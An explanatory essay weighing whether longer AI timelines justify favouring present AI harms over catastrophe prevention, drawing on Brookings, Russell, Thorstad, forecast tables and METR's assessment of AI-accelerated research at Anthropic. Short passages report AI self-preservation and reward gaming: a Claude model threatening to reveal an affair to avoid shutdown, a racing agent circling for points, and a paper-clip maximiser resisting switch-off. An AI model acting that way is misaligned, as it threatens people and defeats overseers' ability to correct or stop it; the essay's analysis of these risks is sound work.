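# Whether longer AI timelines justify putting present harms ahead of distant catastrophe

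## The argument that longer timelines put present harms first

People who fund, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to divide their effort between the harm AI does now and a much larger harm it might do later. Many people hold that if advanced AI is further off than previously thought, more money, staff and political attention should go to present harms. Whether that follows depends on how a few terms are defined and on one premise that supporters of the view seldom argue for.

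*AI timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. A proper forecast is a spread of probabilities over dates (say, a 10 per cent chance by 2030 and an even chance by 2045), and the single year newspapers quote is usually the middle of that spread. The level that matters most to this dispute is *transformative AI*, which is capable enough to change civilisation. It might, for instance, double the pace of technological progress, or be able to take over if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Much of the public debate instead uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work but has no agreed definition. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, compared the definitions of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic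 (smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields), and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI (able to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000). Two forecasters using such different definitions can agree about the technology and still give dates a decade apart.

*Present harms* are injuries that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, non-consensual imagery and harm to vulnerable users. In early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to imitate the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues.

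An *AI catastrophe* is a future event in which AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. None has happened, so writers use imagined examples. The best known comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system far more capable than any human is given the goal of making paper clips. It takes resources from everything else and fights the people who try to switch it off, because it could no longer make paper clips. The machine need not be malicious. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the danger lies in deploying something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, with results that those people cannot predict and may be unable to reverse.

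### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Money, staff and political attention are limited.
2. The catastrophe is now further off than it seemed.
3. Work on preventing it can wait without much loss. (*This premise carries the most weight.*)
4. Present harms are certain and treatable.
5. So resources should move from preventing the catastrophe to reducing present harms.

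A later date frees money for present harms only if safety work can wait, and a forecast of AI capabilities does not show whether it can. Suppose forecasts move from 2035 to 2045. If a safety measure needs twenty years of work, starting in 2025 would have missed the earlier date by ten years but would just meet the later one, so the new forecast makes an early start more worthwhile. If the measure needs only five years, the work can begin in 2040 and the money is free until then.

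The claim that work on catastrophic risk can wait also removes the need to weigh that risk against present harms. The Arup fraud has a known victim, sum and date, while the paper-clip machine is hypothetical but would be far worse if it came. Comparing them would normally mean multiplying a small chance by an enormous loss and defending both numbers. If waiting does almost no harm, that calculation is unnecessary, because work on fraud can be funded first and work on catastrophe later.

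### The Brookings version

The fullest statement of the argument is *Are AI existential risks real*, a commentary that the Washington think tank Brookings published on 11 July 2025. Brookings welcomed policymakers' move away from existential risk at that year's AI Action Summit in Paris. It argued that because resources are "increasingly limited", policymakers and AI researchers should spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent risks.

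Much of the Brookings commentary argues that AI progress had slowed. AI companies had counted on scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, but Brookings argued that by 2024 scaling was bringing diminishing returns. The companies then gave models more computing time to work on each answer. This brought smaller gains, in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where the right answer is known in advance and training can reward it. OpenAI's GPT-5 project had run into trouble, and early in 2025 the company released GPT-4.5, a "modest" improvement that still made up answers about 37 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 60 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Brookings also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches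 would produce AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades".

This evidence is uneven. The AAAI question was about a method and contained no date, so a researcher could doubt scaling and still expect AGI within fifteen years by some other route. Brookings also relied on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that language models have no mechanism for feeling anything. That may be right, but the paper-clip machine could cause a catastrophe without feeling anything. The evidence from particular models went out of date fastest, because OpenAI released GPT-5 within a month and forecasts have changed again since then.

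Brookings's main conclusion from the slowdown was that "there is still plenty of time" to align superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in almost every domain) with human safety, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. That claim about agents described the systems of mid-2025 and is out of date after another year of progress. The inference was also incomplete when it was made, because there is plenty of time only if superintelligence will take longer to arrive than to make safe. Brookings discussed at length when superintelligence might arrive but gave no estimate of how long making it safe would take.

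Its comments on the second are not very reassuring. It called alignment a major unsolved problem and gave examples from existing systems. One program, trained to score points in a racing game, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In Anthropic's tests, a Claude model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down. Brookings thought building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until there is some progress on such problems.

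The Brookings commentary therefore concedes that the existential risk "must eventually be faced and mitigated" if companies want to build such systems, a point that people who cite it for the other side tend to leave out. Brookings wanted research on misalignment to continue in the meantime, arguing that the mundane work of fixing today's models might yield clues to the distant problem. This is the closest the commentary comes to defending the claim that the rest can wait. It is a reasonable start, because work on current models would then cover part of the long-range work, but it relies on a hope about how the research will turn out. The commentary barely describes the urgent harms that should come first.

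### Ng's Mars comparison and Russell's reply

Brookings closed with a remark about overpopulation on Mars that the AI researcher Andrew Ng "is reputed to have said" in 2015. Ng, who was then working at the Chinese search company Baidu, did say it, though the version in circulation differs from the original. The original interview survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Siegel (2015) reposted under the same title on 27 February of that year. Ng said that he did not work on keeping machines from becoming evil, any more than he worked on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In hundreds of years people might be dying of pollution there, he said, and someone might ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

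In the familiar version of the argument, Ng compared *worrying* about evil superintelligence with *worrying* about overpopulation on Mars. The 2015 interview, *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, was about what an engineer can usefully do, which is a narrower question than what anyone ought to care about. Ng gave two reasons. The first was that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. The second was that Ng could not see how to work on the problem productively, which is a stronger claim than Brookings would make ten years later. If it is true, early work is useless and nothing is lost by waiting. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman making the same point in another 2015 interview, where he said safety work before AGI is like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought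 of the idea of cars". Ng was more worried about what smarter machines would do to jobs, which he treated as a present concern.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because no one could say in advance how much time it needed. Russell also thought the Mars comparison was false, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas governments and companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without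 considering what people would breathe when they got there.

The asteroid analogy refutes the argument from distance. It is a weaker reply to Ng's other reason, that he could not tell what to work on, because astronomers who find an asteroid know what sort of object it is and can start on ways to deflect it. Ng's complaint had more force in 2015 than it has now. The point-scoring program and the threatening Claude model are small instances of the failure that Russell fears, and researchers can study them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who oppose the sceptics, add that published safety research already contradicts the claim that nobody can do any.

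The same survey includes a better defence of waiting, from a 2019 interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He argues that AI systems will probably fail in ways short of extinction before they fail fatally, and that people will presumably learn from the early failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast the technology will move or how it will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. These points can both be true. The prospect of small failures is a good reason to postpone work that depends on studying them, but not work that will take decades whatever people learn.

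Others have started from long timelines and reached the same conclusion as Russell. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ran a critique of an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher who expects AGI soon. The critique argued that if AGI were three years away, there would be no time to develop enough new safety methods, and governments might justify nationalising laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers. A later date gives scientists and officials time to prepare properly, and is no reason to stop caring about the risk. The same forecast therefore supports prioritising spending on either present harms or distant catastrophe, depending on what one believes about preparation.

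### Later, unlikely, or good for business

People who deny that catastrophe should come first may mean that it is a long way off, that it is unlikely whatever the date, or that talk of it serves the companies, and they often mean all three. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported Ng saying that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, that there was no clear path to it, and that hype about evil AI served to "whitewash" the more serious problem of lost jobs. These claims need different evidence, and only the one about distance depends on timelines. Brookings takes that position, accepting the danger but arguing about which work should come first. Anyone who agrees should want the order reconsidered if forecasts shorten.

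The philosopher David Thorstad makes a case of the second kind. Many writers argue that advanced AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful in this way. But he observes that money would help with many of his own goals, and he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument supports a prediction of catastrophe only if a wide range of AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds that its leading defences do not show this.

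One of those defences is that people will give machines badly specified goals. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and induces tumours in every living person to speed up the trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Another defence is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a simple model of decision-making, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour actions that keep more options open, and therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which closes every option. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large closed network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can count sheep for ever. By the same theorem, most agents should now prefer Dreamland. So either the danger has an easy remedy, or counting options is of little use in predicting what an agent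 will do.

These are good objections to particular arguments, and Thorstad claims no more than that. A danger can be likely even if nobody has proven it. The GPT-4o exchange is also weak evidence, since a model can give the right moral answer in conversation and behave badly elsewhere, as the Claude model did in Anthropic's tests. The blackmail in those tests, however, falls far short of disempowering humanity.

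Thorstad's objections would be just as strong if sufficiently powerful AI arrived next year. The version of the argument he attacks, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, includes the premise that such systems will become possible by 2070, and Thorstad does not dispute it. He does conclude that doubts about speculative threats may make other causes relatively more attractive, including poverty, global health and climate change as well as the immediate harms of AI.

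The third claim, made by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing to a handful of large companies and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. AI Now argues that warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they present flawed products as all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race with China. It supports this partly with the AAAI survey, and so combines a claim about who benefits with a claim about when AGI will arrive. These claims are separate, because companies would profit from talk of AGI whether it was five years away or fifty, and profiting from a prediction does not make it false.

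Someone dividing a budget can test whether an advocate of present harms is arguing from timelines by asking what the advocate would change if forecasts moved ten years earlier. If the advocate would move money back to preventing catastrophe, the argument depends on timelines. If nothing would change, the advocate has some other reason, perhaps a better one, and should defend it directly.

### What Washington took from GPT-5

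In August 2025 the idea that AGI was further off than expected reached people with power over policy, but they did not conclude that present harms deserved more attention. OpenAI released GPT-5 early that month, and many commentators found it disappointing. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been eager at the start of the year to say that AGI was close, now thought the term was not useful.

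Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He was disputing predictions about the speed and shape of progress more than its date. He said Doomers had predicted a rapid take-off in which one model improved itself and left the rest behind, but the leading models were instead clustering at similar levels. He called the situation "Goldilocks" and allowed that it could change, a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also carried. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, which quotes Krishnan, objects that officials, when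 pressed, defend only a very narrow sense of "imminent", and then make policy as though AGI were decades away.

Sacks does not call for less regulation in his post. But he dismissed fears of mass job loss as "overhyped", and the outcome he feared most was that corporate and state power would combine and "Trust & Safety" would become a means of censorship. In the industry, trust and safety teams deal with fraud, abuse and harmful content, which are a good part of the present harms. Sacks does not propose shifting effort towards those harms. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* similarly observes that a defeat for the doomers would not give researchers and advocates who work on AI ethics the opening that it gives people who want AI to go faster.

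This policy predates GPT-5. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on safety testing on the first day of his term, in January 2025, and three days later signed another on removing barriers to American AI. The August launch gave officials a new but shaky justification for a course they were already on. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* pointed out that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old. The improvement over GPT-4 was much larger. By one estimate, GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person five minutes about half the time, while GPT-5 could do the same with tasks that take two hours and seventeen minutes.

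The mood changed in 2026, when Anthropic produced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government saw it as a threat to national security. Platformer reported that the White House, which had spent a year removing rules, then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120.

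## Measuring how far the forecast has moved

Anyone planning to move money because AI timelines have lengthened should first check that they have. The answer depends on whose forecast they consult, which event it describes and which two dates they compare. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of the first general AI system moved later by almost three years between February 2025 and June 2026. But in the first months of 2026, a research group called the AI Futures Project moved its main forecast earlier by more than a year.

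### The record since 2023

Metaculus combines the predictions of its users. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires much more of a single system than *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). According to Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges cannot tell it from a person), show robotic abilities and score highly on tests of general knowledge and programming. AI that could automate scientific research but could not control a robot arm would not count. Slow progress in robotics can therefore delay this date even while transformative AI gets closer.

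The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones on the way to AI that improves itself. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November the group was mainly forecasting a more advanced milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

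The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It counts a system as AGI only if the system is commercially available and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

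The table gives each forecaster's median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not.

| Forecaster | Event | Median (and when the forecast was current) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (start of 2026); mid-2028 (April 2026) | Earlier, after moving later during 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 (start of 2026); mid-2030 (April 2026) | Earlier, after moving later during 2025 |
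| Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's forecast | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026); 2027 (November 2026) | Earlier |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | January 2026 (2023); May 2027 (July 2025); June 2028 (June 2026); September 2027 (autumn 2026) | Later, then earlier |
| Metaculus | General AI | April 2030 (February 2025); July 2032 (August 2025); February 2033 (June 2026); November 2030 (autumn 2026) | Later, then earlier |
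| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as most of the panel would recognise it | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (April–May 2026) | No earlier date to compare |

The sources disagreed most clearly in the first half of 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected. In June, Metaculus's date for general AI was still later than it had been the previous August. By the autumn, that date had also moved earlier, by more than two years. It is now seven months later than the February 2025 date but twenty months earlier than the August 2025 date, so whether the forecast has lengthened or shortened depends on the starting point.

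Other forecasters changed their timelines in much the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots the forecasts of people who have published at least two precise ones under roughly similar definitions. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, then moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. People therefore had good grounds for saying in late 2025 that timelines had lengthened, but anyone repeating the claim a year later needs newer evidence.

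The forecasts of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are a less reliable measure. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that his estimate for human-level AI shortened from five to ten years in December 2025 to two or three years in October 2026. But The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he sometimes uses urgent language to make governments take the technology seriously.

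Someone arguing for long timelines would most naturally quote the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 2050. It shows that many experts expect AGI late, but not that their forecasts have moved, because there is no earlier date to compare it with. The institute repeated only one question after nine months, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, and both experts and superforecasters shifted their forecasts towards a larger effect.

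The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance. On the same assumption, the experts give AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving before 2039 and a 75 per cent chance before 2065. Without the assumption, the chance by 2039 is nearer 20 per cent (0.8 × 0.25), and the date for an even chance falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions, but they make the panel's timeline even longer than the headline figure suggests. The panel still gives AGI, on a very strict definition, about a one in five chance of arriving within thirteen years.

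The newest AI Futures dates are also conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some members had been assuming this while the group's published notes implied the opposite. The November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. These dates will be too early if governments or companies slow AI down, which is a real possibility now that Amodei has called for a slower pace and several rival laboratories have supported him.

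### How short a long timeline has become

The argument for putting present harms first predates the forecasts in the table, and "long" used to mean a much longer time. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner recalls the debate before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People with short timelines thought that very advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years, and that preparation, which could take decades, should begin at once. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would arrive within about thirty years, so they concluded that researchers should ignore it and work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions.

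Toner found that by 2025 both industry leaders and long-standing sceptics were giving timelines of three to twenty years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who is well known for his long timelines, forecast the full automation of remote work in 2045. Ten years earlier, that forecast would have put him among the people demanding immediate preparation.

A forecast can therefore lengthen by several years, for example from a median of 2030 to 2035, and still be short by the standard both sides used when they first had this argument. Someone whose forecast has moved that far can't adopt the conclusion of the old long-timelines camp without further argument.

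Toner may overstate how far opinion has converged. One commenter on Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them, and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. The commenter thought that long timelines had become short only in technology circles. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives this view some support, since its median of 2050 is outside Toner's range. But the panel was asked about an unusually high bar, and a lower one would presumably produce an earlier median.

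### What a median leaves out

A single year is a convenient summary of a forecast but a poor basis for a plan. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median forecast of 2038 for transformative AI. His 80 per cent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

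Ord thinks that most people should have a spread about this wide, because well-informed people from different fields still disagree and nobody can tell which of them is right. Even Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with the year 2027, had a wide spread when Ord wrote. His forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a median of 2030 and an 80 per cent interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential term, which gives a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent after that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

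A simple model shows what happens to the near-term risk when a median moves. Suppose that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it has not arrived already. If the median is *m* years away, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*).

With a median of 10 years, the yearly chance is about 6.7 per cent and the chance within five years is about 29 per cent. If the median moves to 20 years, these fall to about 3.4 per cent and 16 per cent. Doubling the median roughly halves the near-term risk. Someone who had been spending money purely in proportion to that risk would have reason to cut the spending by nearly half, but not to end it.

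Real forecasts do not have a constant yearly chance. A constant-chance model with Ord's median, which was twelve years away when he gave it, would have a five-year chance of 25 per cent and an 80 per cent interval ending at about 40 years. Ord's own figures are about 20 per cent and 100 years, so he thinks very early arrival is somewhat less likely than in the model, and very late arrival much more likely.

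The shape of a forecast matters because the median and the near-term risk can move by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. Between February and August 2025, the median of Metaculus's general AI forecast moved 27 months later. The date by which users saw a one in four chance of general AI moved only about 14 months later, and the date for a three in four chance moved about 44 months later. Most of the change was at the far end, where it made little difference to what anyone should do in the next few years.

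From August 2025 to the autumn of 2026, the median date moved twenty months earlier and the three-in-four date about five years earlier, but the one-in-four date moved four months later. This was partly because a year had passed without general AI, which ruled out the earliest dates. The overall change is hard to describe as either longer or shorter timelines. A planner concerned with the next five years should ask forecasters directly for the probability of general AI in that period, rather than rely on the median.

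Wide uncertainty does not justify picking the date one prefers. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it will not because the experts also consider that outcome credible. He also thinks it is a mistake to wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably will not do so until the technology is nearly here, when only crude responses will be left.

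### Three errors in reading the evidence

People who argued in 2025 that AI had slowed down tended to make one of three mistakes, and each is fairly easy to recognise.

One mistake is to read a single model launch as a trend. Many commentators did this with GPT-5, judging it by what people had hoped for. A better comparison is with a long series of models measured in the same way. One such series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours, and the experts it surveyed expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured a preview of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

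Other results from 2026 went the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from 2025 against what happened. He had predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. The figure reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has argued publicly for early AGI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but he also counts his own misses. He notes too that, despite this fast progress on tests and in sales, AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

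Overreacting to one piece of evidence can also make timelines too short. In August, Lifland and his colleagues wrote that their timelines had barely changed. They say the biggest single reason for their November forecast was one report about one company. They published that forecast quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. If a disappointing launch is weak evidence of a slowdown, one alarming report should not be treated as proof of faster progress.

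Treating the median as a deadline is another mistake. Planners make it when they subtract today's date from the median and call the difference the time available. On Ord's figures, someone who plans to be ready in 2038 accepts an even chance of being too late. Critics make the same mistake when they call a forecaster wrong because the named year has passed. Even if a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the event will come after the median half the time. The Decoder reported that in 2023 Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in January 2026. That month passed, and the question is still open. This counts somewhat against them, but much less than missing a deadline would. Ord expects a similar reaction when 2027 ends, because many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although the year was meant as an early example even when it was being written.

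The third mistake is to infer from slower gains in pretraining that all gains have slowed. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, when it learns from a huge body of text. The Brookings commentary, for example, draws a conclusion about AI as a whole from evidence about making models bigger. Pretraining is one of four sources of progress that Todd identified in March 2025. The others are reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), giving a model more computing time for each answer, and building software that lets it act as an agent. Todd finds that all four have continued to work, and someone who disputes his judgement about pretraining would still have to account for the other three.

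Todd adds a reason people are slow to notice progress. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so a model that gains two points near the bottom looks as if it has barely improved.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important results of 2026 concern AI's contribution to its own development, because a forecast that assumes a constant rate of progress will give too late a date if progress is speeding up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with access to internal data and employees. In their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said the true figure might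 be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the company's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause, which is a problem for measuring progress by scale alone. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Human researchers were still in charge and used the models mostly as assistants.

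Lifland and colleagues turned this into a forecast. They estimated that AI had raised the overall pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate (80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Under even the most aggressive of their models, which was only three months old, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent. They then extrapolated several trends. Their main results for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and all the forecasters now think it will probably come in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

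These dates depend heavily on the estimate of 1.9, and other reasonable methods give quite different numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. If 1.4 were right and AI's share were still 80 per cent, AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.3, a noticeable but much smaller effect.

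Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial reason to appear to be pulling ahead. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the models. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to do.

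Anthropic makes a similar claim in the filing for its share sale, saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating the work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, interprets it to mean that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

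Employees' estimates of their own productivity deserve less weight. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast. Some of that gap may come from work that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, and some is probably exaggeration. An Anthropic survey in April had found an average speed-up of about 4 times for coding, whereas a METR study that the AI Futures Project cites found between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, but this effect would have to be very large to close the gap between the survey and the study.

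The strongest doubts come from records of ordinary work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, AI could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predicted. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

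Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a research laboratory by itself. It is a weaker objection to METR's main finding, because an assistant that can be trusted only with sixteen-minute tasks might still save a researcher several hours a day. The evidence may also hide some progress, since people tend to hand over harder tasks as models improve. But for AI to replace human researchers in 2027, the length of real tasks it can finish would have to start rising much faster than it did that autumn. OpenAI now publishes the figures monthly.

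## Checking whether the two kinds of work compete

Moving resources away from catastrophe prevention helps address present harms only if both kinds of work draw on the same supply. Within a fixed budget, they do. If a foundation has $10 million for AI, every dollar it spends on one is unavailable for the other. The public argument is broader, that attention to catastrophe takes resources from work on present harms across society as a whole. This could be true of some resources but not others.

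Public attention can grow, because an alarming story may lead people to read more about AI in general. Legislators' time is more limited, since a committee can hold only so many hearings in a session. Grant money for work on distant catastrophe may come out of an existing programme, or from a donor who would never have funded work on discrimination. Skilled staff are probably the hardest to move between the two kinds of work, because someone who studies the inner workings of language models may be no good at auditing a bank's lending.

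The displacement rate is how much present-harms work loses for each unit that catastrophe work gains. Within the foundation's fixed budget, the rate is 1. If it is 0.2 across the whole field and the process also runs in reverse, cutting $10 million from catastrophe work would return about $2 million to present-harms work, and the other $8 million would go elsewhere. A negative rate would mean that concern about catastrophe also brings in support for work on present harms.

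### The distraction claim

Critics usually assert that attention to distant catastrophe takes a lot away from present harms. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that dwelling on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, was more specific, saying that resources and legislators' attention were being lost. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out a catastrophe.

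Writers are still making this claim after the events of 2026. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* complains that fear of autonomous superintelligence has "diverted time and attention from the far more obvious risks" of people misusing AI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* focuses more on who gets heard, arguing that journalists treat industry insiders with awe while ignoring critics or labelling them sceptics.

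In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, where Mitchell's remark also appears, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned the claim into premises that can be checked. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects that together draw effort away from present harms: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future as well.

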